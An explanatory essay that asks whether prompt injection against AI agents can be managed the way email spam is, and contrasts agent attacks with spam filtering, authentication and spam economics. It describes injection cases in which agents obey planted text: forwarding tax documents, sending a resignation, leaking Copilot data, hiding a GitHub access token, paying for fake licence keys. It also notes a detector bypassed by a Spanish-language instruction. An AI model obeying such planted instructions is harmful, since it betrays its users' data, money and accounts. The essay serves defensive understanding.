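# Can Prompt Injection Be Managed Like Email Spam? Where the Comparison Fails and Where It Holds

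## What does it mean to say prompt injection can be managed like spam?

An AI agent is a system built around a large language model that reads content and uses tools to act for its user, for example by sending email, browsing websites or running code. Prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. Attacks on agents are usually indirect, meaning that the attacker plants the text in something the agent will read while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. The term dates from 2022, and the weakness is still open. Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a foundation that ranks software security risks, called it an "unresolved problem" at the Infosecurity Europe conference in 2026.

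*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the unread messages in an inbox. One message, sent by an attacker, tells the agent to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. If the agent follows the message, it can send the attacker the documents because it already has access to the mailbox and a tool for sending mail. OpenAI also demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. A planted email told the agent to send a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf.

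In June 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that resembles the inbox example. Hackread described it in *You can't patch your way out of prompt injection*. The attacker only had to send an ordinary-looking email. When the user later asked Copilot something about the inbox, the assistant fetched that email, followed the instructions inside it and sent private data out, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft patched the flaw.

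### Why the model cannot simply ignore the email

When the user asks for a summary, the agent's software assembles one long text containing the developer's standing instructions, then the user's request, then the contents of each email as the agent fetches it. The software splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model repeatedly computes which token is likely to come next. The model produces both the summary and any command to send a message this way, and it processes an email's tokens with the same calculation as the user's.

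Developers mark off the sections and train models to put the developer's and the user's words first, but the marks are part of the same input, and the priority is a learned tendency that the right wording can overcome. In *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022), software developer Simon Willison asked for model interfaces that would keep instructions and untrusted text truly separate. He added in 2024 that the separate "system prompt" most vendors now offer had not proved fully reliable. Targeted training helps but is not enough alone, according to a Center for Internet Security report summarised by Help Net Security in *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026).

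Security engineers have already fixed a similar confusion in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text directly into a query, a visitor who types SQL can read or change the whole database. The fix is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the text can never run as a command. Many people who know this history expect an equivalent fix for prompt injection.

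The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it is dangerous to expect prompt injection to be fixed the way SQL injection was. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, its technical director for platforms research, argued that the SQL fix works because databases handle commands and data differently, and the fix enforces that difference. A language model has no such difference to enforce, he said, because it only ever predicts the "next token". Detecting attacks, training models to rank instructions, and highlighting which text is data all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that people can trick into using powers they don't have themselves. He advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and considering not using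 a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

Developers have a complete fix for SQL injection, yet Malwarebytes pointed out in *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) that such attacks still occur 27 years after the first documented one.

### The argument from spam

If no complete fix is coming, the obvious next thought is that people may be able to live with the problem, and email spam is the standard example of a security nuisance that people learned to live with. Put as premises, the argument runs:

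1. Nobody ever solved email spam. Spammers still send it and some of it still arrives.
2. Filters that learned from huge numbers of past messages made spam tolerable anyway, and people went on using email.
3. Prompt injection is a contest of the same kind, in which attackers keep changing their text and defenders keep updating their defences.
4. So training and scale will make prompt injection tolerable too, without anyone solving it.

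The claim that prompt injection is "of the same kind" as spam is more controversial than the history of spam, because two contests can both be endless and still differ in whatever made one of them bearable. A supermarket can stay open despite losing some of its stock to shoplifters every year, but that doesn't mean a bank can tolerate theft from its vault.

The spam version of the argument is common but has no well-known author. The closest published versions compare prompt injection with other nuisances. In the December 2025 post that contains the inbox example, OpenAI compared the problem to online "scams and social engineering" (tricking people rather than breaking machines) and did not expect anyone to solve it completely. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) had compared it to phishing and to the computer viruses of the early 2000s. Neither post mentions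 spam. Commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, have had a similar argument, with one side holding that tricking a model is no different in kind from phishing an employee.

OpenAI's reason for optimism is close to the "training and scale" step above. The company trained a language model to act as an attacker. This model proposes an injection, tests it in a simulator that returns a full record of how the target agent would reason and act, and revises the attack several times before choosing a final version. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that succeeded and releases the hardened model to every Atlas user. Because the company can see its own models' reasoning and has a great deal of computing power, it hopes to find attacks before outsiders do and make them steadily harder to carry out. Some security researchers doubt that this is enough. Charlie Eriksen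 of Aikido Security said that such testing catches obvious failures without changing the underlying dynamic (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

Joshua Saxe (2025) is the closest thing to a named optimist outside the vendors. In *AI security notes 6/27*, he proposed that people think of prompt injection detectors as they do other detection and response tools, which security teams use to catch and contain intrusions. In September 2025 he went further, heading an edition of his newsletter with the claim that prompt injection can be brought under control "without any technical miracles".

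Donn Felker does name spam filters, but draws the opposite lesson from them. In *I Built a Prompt Injection Guard in 48 Hours*, he tuned a small detection model until it scored about 0.97 out of 1 on his own tests, using a measure that rewards catching attacks and penalises false alarms (harmless items that the defence blocks). Then he wrote an instruction in Spanish to read a file of secrets and post it to a website, and the detector let it through. He concluded that this is an unwinnable game, the same one that spam filters "have been losing for decades". Most people who use email, though, would probably say that the filters work well enough. Felker and the optimists agree that spam never stopped, but disagree about whether a contest that never ends counts as a defeat.

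### Tolerable for what?

The claim that prompt injection can be managed like spam has a weak reading and a strong one, and much of the disagreement comes from people defending one reading while their opponents attack the other.

The weak reading is that training, filtering and quick patching can reduce the risk, which hardly anybody denies. David C recommends techniques that make injection harder. Willison allowed in 2022 that a 95% effective defence may be good enough for some applications, and Willison (2026) wrote in June that the laboratories' training does seem to make these attacks much harder.

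The strong reading is that the risk will fall far enough for people to give agents logged-in access to a mailbox, a bank account or a company's code, and then let them read whatever strangers have written. The spam comparison is reassuring only if this reading holds, since an agent without that access or without outside text is much less useful. OpenAI's goal is for users to be able to trust the agent as they would a highly competent, security-aware colleague. In the same post, however, OpenAI gives much more cautious advice, telling users to keep the agent logged out where they can, check each confirmation request, and avoid broad orders such as dealing with all their email. So OpenAI asserts the weak reading and treats the strong one as a goal. Evidence that attacks now succeed less often directly supports the weak reading, but whether it supports the strong one depends on how low the success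 rate has to go.

By March 2026 OpenAI had also moved away from relying on filters. In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu wrote that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering. Their example is a bland email about "restructuring materials" that tells the reader's assistant it has full authority to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user made one particular request. They wrote that software that classifies incoming text as malicious or harmless usually misses such messages, because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context. They recommend adding limits on what a deceived agent can do.

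### Two early objections

In the best-known objection, Willison wrote in 2022 that a security solution that works 99% of the time is no good, because adversaries will look for the remaining 1%. Suppose each attempt on an agent has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. An attacker then has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting through at least once in 100 tries, and a 95% chance in 300. Blocking 99% of attempts is therefore good enough for a spam filter but leaves an agent vulnerable to anyone who can keep trying.

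People often reply that no security fix is ever perfect. Willison hears this so often that he wrote a standard answer. He argues that parameterised queries, correctly applied, stop SQL injection every time, so it is reasonable to want a complete fix. This seems right about SQL, but it shows only that some flaws have complete fixes, not that a system without one is unusable.

Real attempts are also not independent. A trick that a model resists once it will often resist again, and a trick that works may keep working until somebody notices. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026) is one developer's account of publishing an agent's email address and inviting people to make it leak a secret. Some 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders arrived within three days, and Willison later put the total at 6,000 failed attempts. At a success rate of 1%, 6,000 straight failures would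 be all but impossible, so the rate for that crowd and that agent must have been far lower. Willison still would not deploy a system in which one injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failures don't guarantee that the next attacker will fail. The force of the 99% objection therefore depends on how many tries an attacker gets before someone reacts, and on what one success is worth. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) welcomed the company's plan to watch its whole user base for new attack patterns, which should shorten the time each one works but would not protect its first victims.

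*OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, raises a different objection. It argues that scams exploit human inattention and trust, and people can learn to be careful, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in the model that the vendor is responsible for fixing. Comparing the two, it says, shifts responsibility onto users or excuses agents for being as gullible as people. This is a fair point about responsibility but a weaker reason to think prompt injection can't be managed, because vendors can train models too. They can do so more efficiently than employers can train staff, since one update reaches every copy. The drawback is that every copy also shares the same weaknesses, which a commenter in the Hacker News discussion compared to a disease running through a field of cloned plants.

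### What the comparison requires

Neither objection settles the matter, since each depends on how attackers behave and what agents can access. The spam argument succeeds only if the four conditions that let filters make spam tolerable also hold for agents.

1. Attacks come in bulk. A spammer sends near-identical messages to very many people, so the first reports help to protect everyone else. An attacker who writes a single injection for a single target leaves defenders no earlier copies to learn from.
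2. Labels are plentiful. A label is a reliable mark on an example saying whether it is malicious, and a filter needs a great many of them, on harmless items as well as hostile ones.
3. Senders have reputations. A mail server can score a sending address, server or domain on its past behaviour before it considers a word of the message. An agent may be reading a stranger's comment on a website that everybody trusts.
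4. Misses are cheap. A miss is a malicious item that the defence lets through. A missed spam message usually costs its reader a few seconds, whereas the miss in OpenAI's inbox example costs the user a set of tax documents.

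## How did email spam become tolerable without being solved?

Spam still makes up about half of all email, which is probably as precise an estimate as the evidence allows. Kaspersky (2026), a Russian security company, classed 44.99% of all email sent worldwide in 2025 as spam. TechRadar's *Only 13% of emails sent worldwide were actually written by humans* reports that only 44% of the email sent to customers of the web host Hostinger in January 2026 reached an inbox. Results vary with the mail examined. Kaspersky's annual report, *Spam and phishing in 2025*, traced 32.5% of spam to Russia, whereas *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) traced 67.54% of the spam in its test of email filters to the United States.

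Very little of this reaches anyone. In *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Google claims to block more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. That is about 14 billion a day, close to the nearly 15 billion that Kumaran (2023) gave for Gmail in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*.

Nobody outside Google can check its 99.9% figure, which looks a little too good. If the 15 billion messages blocked each day are 99.9% of the total, about 15 million get through. Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users, so the average user would see one unwanted message every five or six months, which is fewer than many people would report. Google may be counting a lot of crude traffic that any mail server would refuse, and it can only count the misses it finds out about. But even if ten times as much got through, the average user would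 see only about two unwanted messages a month.

### One message on its way to an inbox

Suppose a spammer infects somebody's home PC and uses it to send an advert for cheap pills, with the name of a well-known pharmacy chain in the From line.

To deliver the message, the PC has to connect to the recipient's mail server, which reveals the PC's IP address, the number that identifies it on the internet. The server looks up the address in blocklists, databases of addresses that have recently sent spam. Blocklist operators collect many of these addresses with spamtraps, mailboxes that no real person uses, so any mail sent to them is almost certainly unwanted. The server can also check that the address and a domain name point to each other in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory. If the PC fails either check, the server can refuse the message before receiving its contents.

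Blocklists work quickly against machines that send a lot. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) studied Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers under one operator's control) that sent large amounts of spam. They found that 81% of 40,864 Storm machines appeared on one large blocklist at some point. Most of those were already listed before the researchers saw them receive any orders to send spam, and the others were typically listed within an hour and a half afterward.

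If the PC isn't on a blocklist, the server tests whether the message really comes from the pharmacy chain. The original design of email is no help here, because a sender can type any address into the From line. Three later standards fill the gap, using records that the owner of a domain publishes in DNS:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) is a list of the servers that may send mail for the domain. The receiving server checks whether the machine that connected to it is on the list.
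- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) is a digital signature. The sending server signs the message with a private key, and the receiving server checks the signature against a public key in the domain's DNS record.
- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these checks to the address that the reader sees. A message passes only if SPF or DKIM has passed for a domain that matches the From line. The owner's record also asks receivers to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

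| Check | What a pass proves | What a pass does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | The domain in the message's hidden return address allows this server to send its mail | That this domain has anything to do with the From line |
| DKIM | The owner of the signing domain takes responsibility for the message, and nobody has changed the signed parts since | That the signing domain matches the From line |
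| DMARC | The domain in the From line authorised the message | That the domain's owner is honest, or that nobody has hijacked one of its accounts |

The fake pharmacy message fails DMARC if the chain has published a DMARC record, because the PC is not one of the chain's servers and can't produce its signature. Google's *Top 10 Gmail sender issues* recommends DMARC to stop others from impersonating a domain. But the spammer could register a domain with a similar name, set up all three records correctly and pass every check. Authentication establishes which domain is responsible for a message, so a message that passes can still be spam.

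Knowing the sender's domain is still useful, because the server can keep a record of how each domain behaves. A new domain with no history gets little trust, and Google tells bulk senders to increase their volume gradually. If people complain about a domain's mail, or if it sends to spamtraps, its reputation falls and more of its mail goes to spam. A pharmacy chain has good reason to protect a domain it has used for twenty years. A spammer can abandon a domain and buy another, but each new one starts with little trust.

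If the message passes these checks, a classifier scores it using its text, its links and the server's information about the sender. If the score is above a threshold, the message goes to the spam folder. This keeps doubtful messages out of the inbox without deleting them, which is useful because people mind losing a real email much more than seeing an unwanted one.

If the advert still reaches the inbox and the reader clicks "report spam", the click counts as a complaint against the sender and gives the classifier an example labelled as spam. Moving a real message out of the spam folder gives it an example labelled as legitimate. Because the spammer has sent nearly the same advert to a very large number of people, the first few reports help the provider catch the remaining copies, or move them before most recipients have looked.

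Users do this labelling without pay because they want the message gone. In *Email scams surge over the holiday* (2024), Wen, a Gmail product director, wrote that Google had trained a language model on phishing, malware and spam, and that it blocked 20% more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. But user reports don't always get through. APWG, an industry group that tracks phishing, recorded 45% fewer spam campaigns in the last quarter of 2025 than in the quarter before, and noted that mail systems were stopping users from forwarding phishing emails to it.

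### How a filter weighs words

The first spam filters looked for particular words. MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) describes two problems with this approach. Words such as "Viagra" and "unsubscribe" also appear in legitimate mail, and spammers soon began writing "V1agra". The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing rules of this kind. A rule that looked only for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false alarms. Catching the last few per cent was much harder, and stricter rules blocked more of his legitimate mail.

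*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) described a program that learns from examples which words indicate spam. It counts how often each word occurs in a collection of spam and a collection of good mail, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the evidence from the words in a new message.

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so that before reading a message the odds that it is spam are 1 to 1. Word A appears in 10% of spam and 0.5% of good mail. It is 20 times as common in spam, so finding it multiplies the odds by 20. Word B appears in 5% of spam and 1% of good mail, so finding it multiplies the odds by 5. If the filter treats the words as independent, the calculation for a message containing both is:

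odds of spam = 1 × (10% ÷ 0.5%) × (5% ÷ 1%) = 1 × 20 × 5 = 100

Odds of 100 to 1 are a probability of 100/101, or about 99%. Neither word alone would have given that probability. The starting odds matter too. If only one message in 1,000 were spam, the same two words would give a probability of about 9%.

Real words aren't independent. "Pills" and "prescription" tend to appear together, so a filter that multiplies their odds counts some of the same evidence twice, and its scores come out too extreme. This does less harm than it might, because the filter only has to put a message on the right side of a threshold. Graham set his threshold at 90% and found that the exact value hardly mattered, since few messages scored in the middle.

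Graham started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones. His program analyzed the headers and formatting code as well as the visible text, and combined the spam probabilities of the fifteen words furthest from neutral. To reduce false alarms, it counted each word's occurrences in good mail twice. It found clues that he wouldn't have thought of, such as "ff0000", the code for bright red, which was as strong a sign of spam as any pornographic term. He reported that the program missed fewer than 5 spams per 1,000, with no false alarms.

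That result comes from one mailbox, Graham's own, which was unusual because he often received email about Lisp, a programming language that spammers never mentioned. The word "Lisp" was therefore strong evidence that a message was legitimate. For this reason, Graham wanted every user to have a filter trained on their own mail, with two delete buttons, one of them for spam. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham (2003) credited the method to two papers from a 1998 conference.

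Coding Horror's *Some Plan(s) for Spam* also describes a programmer's success with a Bayesian filter, which was 95% accurate within a day, 97% within a week and nearly 99% after two months. Later filters use much more complex models than word counts, but they still need a large and growing supply of labelled mail, both good and bad.

### The arms race

Disguising a word's spelling can backfire against a filter that keeps learning. Graham pointed out that the disguised spelling is stronger evidence of spam than the original word, because hardly anyone writes it in an ordinary email. So spammers tried adding harmless words, often copied from books or news stories and sometimes hidden as white text on a white background.

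The example above shows why word-stuffing can work. Suppose the spammer adds a word that appears in 2% of good mail and 0.1% of spam. This divides the odds that the message is spam by 20, from 100 to 1 down to 5 to 1. Another such word brings them down to 1 to 4, a 20% probability of spam, and the message gets through. However, the spammer has to guess which words look innocent to a particular recipient's filter. One spam got past Graham's own filter because it happened to mention programming languages and the surname of one of his friends. If many spammers add the same words, those words also become more common in spam and stop helping.

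In the mid-2000s, spammers began putting the whole advert inside a picture, so filters that counted words had almost no text to analyze. Defenders responded by extracting text from images and matching pictures against fingerprints of known spam images, and spammers then varied each picture slightly.

Kanich and colleagues explain that once mail servers began refusing known spam addresses, spammers had to send through botnets, networks of other people's computers whose addresses were not yet blocked. Content filters then pushed spammers to make each message different, so the operators of the Storm botnet sent every infected machine a template, a list of recipients and sets of words to insert. Filters also led spammers to send more email to make up for the messages that were blocked.

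Graham had predicted that spammers would stop if filters became good enough, and in January 2004 Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that spam would be solved within two years. Gates's ideas included making the sender's computer solve a small puzzle for each message, or having the sender risk a payment that an annoyed recipient could keep. Email providers never adopted either idea on a large scale, and puzzles would probably have done little against botnets, which get their computing power free. By 2008 spam had reached over 120 billion messages a day, according to one industry estimate.

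Both were wrong about the volume of spam but right to treat it as a business problem, because spammers have no reason to send messages that don't earn more than they cost.

### What a spammer earned

Kanich and colleagues wanted to know how many spam emails it takes to make a sale. Spammers don't publish their accounts, and the researchers could not legally or ethically send spam themselves, so they infiltrated the Storm botnet. Its operators sent instructions through relays to the infected machines that did the mailing, and the researchers ran eight of these relays. They changed the links in the instructions that passed through, so that emails Storm was going to send anyway led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. The copy of the pharmacy site worked until checkout, then showed an error. The researchers counted anyone who reached that point as a sale, though they couldn't tell whether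 the person would have paid.

They did this for three campaigns and about 469 million emails. The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days and went as follows:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Emails the machines tried to send | 347,590,389 |
| Emails that a mail server accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |

That is one sale for every 12.4 million emails. Blocklists and dead addresses accounted for much of the loss at the first step, and spam filters then caught most of the remaining emails. The researchers had added test accounts to the mailing lists to measure this filtering. Hotmail let none of the pharmacy spam into the test inboxes, Gmail let in about one message in 15,000, and a commercial filter at the researchers' university let in about one in 760.

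The 28 sales would have brought in $2,731.88. The researchers' relays handled only about 1.5% of Storm's traffic, so the whole campaign may have earned around $7,000 a day on average, and $9,500 on days when it was active. If Storm had sent pharmacy spam continuously, it would have earned about $3.5 million a year at the active-day rate. But online pharmacies typically gave the spammer about half of each sale, which leaves roughly $1,366 from these emails, or $3.93 per million sent. The going rate for hiring someone to send spam was just under $80 per million, so the mailing would have cost more than $25,000.

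Paying someone else to send the spam would therefore have been worthwhile only if it were about 20 times cheaper. Because Storm kept sending pharmacy spam, Kanich and colleagues guessed that its operators were advertising the pills themselves, and that their main expense was paying two or three good programmers.

A margin this thin is easy to remove. Suppose a spammer with the same sales earns $3.93 per million messages and pays $3 to send them, for a profit of 93 cents. The campaign loses money if the cost of sending rises by a dollar, perhaps because blocklists force the spammer to infect new machines more often. It also loses money if better filters stop a quarter of the messages that used to get through, because income then falls to $2.95. Going from blocking 99.8% of spam to 99.9% hardly changes what a user notices, but it halves the number of messages that arrive and so roughly halves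 sales.

The researchers warned strongly against applying their conversion rates to other campaigns. Twenty-eight sales is a small sample, and the price of hired delivery came from anecdotal reports. But the general relationship doesn't depend on the exact figures. Spam filters made many campaigns not worth running by stopping enough messages, without having to stop them all.

Spam continues because mail is so cheap to send from infected machines that some campaigns still make money. The ones that survive tend to earn more from each success. A fraudster who takes $10,000 from each victim can get by with one-hundredth the response rate of a pill seller who takes $100 per sale.

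### The 2024 rules for bulk senders

For most of email's history, authentication was optional. In 2022 Google began requiring some form of it for mail sent to Gmail addresses, and according to Kumaran, the number of unauthenticated messages users received fell by 75%. In October 2023 he announced stricter rules for senders of more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses, and Yahoo supported them with plans of its own.

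Since February 2024, bulk senders have had to authenticate their mail with SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC record and let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click. In its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Google also tells them to keep the share of their mail that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. Messages from all of a company's subdomains count toward the threshold of 5,000 a day, and a sender who crosses it even once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. The unsubscribe rule probably also makes spam reports more accurate as labels, since people who are merely tired of a newsletter have less reason to report it.

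Google enforced the rules in stages. Senders who broke them got temporary errors at first, and in April 2024 Google began rejecting some of their mail. In November 2025 it announced that it was stepping up temporary and permanent rejections. Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) points out that the requirements hadn't changed, only the enforcement. Microsoft introduced similar rules in mid-2025, according to PowerDMARC's *Gmail Enforcement 2025*. PowerDMARC sells tools for complying with such rules.

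Kumaran later reported that Gmail users had received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, or 265 billion fewer in 2024, according to tech360.tv. Much of that mail was never spam, because many legitimate companies had not set up their authentication records. The drop still helps, since filters now have fewer honest but unidentified senders to mistake for spammers. Google and Yahoo could impose authentication on senders worldwide because few businesses can tolerate having their mail rejected by both.

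### What still gets through

APWG observed 3.8 million phishing attacks in 2025, slightly more than the year before. Răileanu and Luca, who test commercial filters for the security publication Virus Bulletin, found that the phishing emails of summer 2026 were hard to block. The messages looked like ordinary invoices, bank notices and subscription renewals. Many came from plausible or properly authenticated senders, and their links led to pages that could appear harmless to an automated scanner.

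Some attackers send their email through services that already have a good reputation. In 2025 Kaspersky found scammers abusing OpenAI's feature for inviting colleagues to a team (SunStar, *Kaspersky reports 15% growth in malicious email attacks in 2025*). The scammers could send their text from genuine OpenAI addresses, so checking the sender didn't help. Other attackers put links inside QR codes, which hide them from some filters and move the victim to a phone that may be less well protected.

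Criminals also write to one chosen employee at a time, posing as a manager or a supplier. Such a message doesn't go to thousands of other people who could report it, and it can earn the sender far more than a sale of pills. Most of what still gets past the filters lacks at least one of the features that made ordinary spam easy to control.

### The conditions that made it work

1. Attacks came in bulk, because one sale took about 12 million emails.
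2. Labels were plentiful, because users marked spam to be rid of it and their ordinary mail supplied the harmless examples.
3. Senders had reputations, because every email arrives from some address and a few large providers could force legitimate senders to identify themselves.
4. Misses were cheap, because the last check was a person, who could usually recognise the advert and delete it.

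## Do attackers hit agents in bulk, like spammers, or one target at a time?

Attackers do both, though not very often so far. Most injections researchers have found are crude text left where any agent might read it. A much smaller number address a particular agent by name. The difference matters because two of the other conditions depend on bulk attacks. A filter can collect many reports of a message, and a sender can build up a record, only when there are many messages.

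### Why copies help the defender

Suppose a spammer sends a million copies of an advert, one recipient in 1,000 reports it, and the email provider blocks it after 20 reports. The block starts after about 20,000 deliveries, so reports from the first 2% of recipients protect the other 98%. Sending ten million copies wouldn't help the spammer, because the block would still start after about 20,000. If the campaign is a single message, there are no later recipients for a block to protect.

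The operators of the Storm botnet varied the wording of their spam by filling in templates, but software can still group such messages by measuring how many words they share or by looking for things that stay the same, such as a link or an image. To avoid being grouped, the spammer has to change everything the copies have in common, and some of it, such as a registered domain, costs money.

### Email's exception: business email compromise

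Criminals who write to one person at a time avoid all of this. In business email compromise (BEC), a criminal impersonates someone the victim trusts, sometimes from a hijacked mailbox, and asks for a payment to an account the criminal controls. The email may contain no link or attachment, and its wording may not appear in any other email.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has the latest American figures, which come from complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3).

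| Crime type, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | about $1,100 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | about $123,000 |

Business email compromise (BEC) made up 2.5% of all complaints and 15% of all losses, and only investment fraud cost victims more. Reported BEC losses have stayed near $3 billion for three years, including $2.95 billion in 2023 and $2.77 billion in 2024. Over the same period, complaints about phishing and spoofing fell by 36%.

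Complaints are a poor test of filters, though. CyberScoop pointed out that an unknown number of victims never report the crime, and the FBI has no count of the BEC emails that filters stopped. Better filtering probably doesn't explain the whole fall in phishing complaints, since APWG counted slightly more phishing attacks in 2025 than in 2024. The figures do support the narrower claim that the filtering that made bulk mail tolerable has not done the same for targeted fraud.

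Companies live with BEC too, in that they haven't stopped using email, but much of what limits the damage happens outside the mailbox. An FBI team asks banks to freeze stolen transfers, and in 2025 it froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake in 3,900 cases of BEC and other fraud.

One of those cases shows that criminals who target individual victims sometimes reuse resources too. In March 2025 a house buyer in Missouri received an email that appeared to come from a title company, with instructions to wire over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI's team had the account frozen. In April a city government office in Oregon, with no obvious connection to the buyer, sent $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the transfer, which allowed the sender's bank to recall it.

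### What researchers have found in the wild

In April 2026 Google published a search for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. The researchers first looked for typical phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Most of the matches were harmless, because people who write about prompt injection quote examples of it. Google's Gemini model then judged whether each suspicious passage belonged to the page's subject or looked out of place, and people checked the results. They found several kinds of injection:

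- pranks, such as hidden text telling an AI assistant to change its tone
- guidance from website owners about what an AI summary should include
- attempts to make assistants recommend one business over others
- attempts to keep AI agents away, including one that sent them to a page of endless text
- a small number of attempts to steal data
- commands that would delete the files on a user's computer

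The attempts at theft and destruction were mostly simple, and many looked like experiments by individual website owners. Google did not find attackers making significant use of the more advanced data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025.

Google also found that the malicious categories grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. That is a fast rise for three months, but Google did not say how many pages were involved, and if the starting number was small, a few website owners could account for the increase. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, anything behind a login, and all private email. An attacker going after one company's agent would probably use one of those places.

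For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases and confirmed 12,075 injections, or about ten per million addresses. Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387. The most common injection told AI systems to return random numbers. Only 13 tried to extract secrets or hidden instructions, while about 7,000 were defensive, for example telling AI systems not to reuse personal information.

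The same study has the best evidence that injections come in bulk. When the researchers grouped the injections by the words they shared, 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. A filter that matched those 54 templates would catch nearly everything in the collection, and spam filters rely on the same kind of repetition.

But a search for known phrases will mostly find injections that use those phrases. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss injections that are disguised, not in English or newly worded, and a carefully written attack is likely to be at least one of these. So the 95% figure describes the injections that are easy to find, and the rest are probably less repetitive.

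Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, avoided this problem by searching for hidden text instead of particular words. They studied GitHub, a site where developers share code and anyone with an account can post a bug report (an "issue") on a public project. Many projects now use AI agents to read and sort these reports. A report can contain comments that GitHub doesn't display to people but the agent receives as part of the text.

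When Nakibly and Babo searched one month of GitHub posts for a list of phrases, 116 of the 123 candidates left after an initial clean-up were false alarms. They then extracted the hidden text from about 142.7 million issues, comments and proposed code changes, classified it with language models and reviewed what was left by hand. They confirmed 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items.

These attacks look much less like spam. Of the 43, 24 addressed a specific agent run by the project, and nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, which the attackers must have looked up in the project's files. One of the nine appeared in July 2026 on the page for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. People saw an ordinary bug report about API keys, but a hidden part addressed the agent that looks for duplicate reports. It named the tool that agent uses to run commands and told the agent to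 put a disguised copy of the project's access token where a later step might reveal it.

Even here, some attacks came in bulk. One account posted the same bait in eleven of its own projects, asking any agent that worked on them to follow the account and promote its other projects. Six other attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use for testing, so some of the 43 may have been tests rather than crimes. The attacks did not clearly become more frequent. In the four months with complete data on new issues and code changes, the researchers found 15, 5, 8 and 4 attacks, with the eleven copies all in the first month.

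Two security companies have looked for attacks closer to ordinary crime. In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two campaigns that used search results to bring agents to fake websites. The first site posed as documentation for a Python library. Its hidden text told coding agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error and explained how to pay for it. Zscaler found ten GitHub projects that led to similar sites. The second site impersonated DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, and its hidden text told AI systems to rank it as the official site.

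Zscaler tested both sites on an agent it had built, running 26 different language models in turn. Four of the models paid for the fake key. Two others judged the DeBank site to be genuine in some conditions, but none did when Zscaler also gave them the real site. These were Zscaler's own agents in a sandbox, and the one that paid had no spending limit, so the company's claim of "measurable real-world impact" is too strong. The attacker's cryptocurrency address had received payments, but for larger amounts than the site requested, so they may have come from an earlier scam. Zscaler, which sells protection against such sites, did not report that anyone else's agent had paid. The sites show that criminals are trying this, but not how often or whether it works.

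Bertiger and Wescott, who work for the email security company Sublime, mostly see hidden text in email that is meant to fool the filter. One scam email contained a passage from a real Adidas newsletter in size-zero letters. This is the old trick of stuffing spam with innocent words, and it hardly counts as prompt injection. They say that text ordering an AI to misbehave, the kind of prompt injection that makes headlines, is less than 1% of what they see, and that attacks on agents that manage mailboxes are mostly demonstrations. They expect this to change once such agents are common.

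### One page, every user of the same model

For now, most of the attacks researchers can find are crude and spread widely, which supports the comparison with spam. But the comparison depends on attackers having to choose between a generic message for millions of people and a careful one for a single person. Criminals who commit business email compromise (BEC) do have to choose, because an email about one firm's unpaid invoice makes no sense to anyone else.

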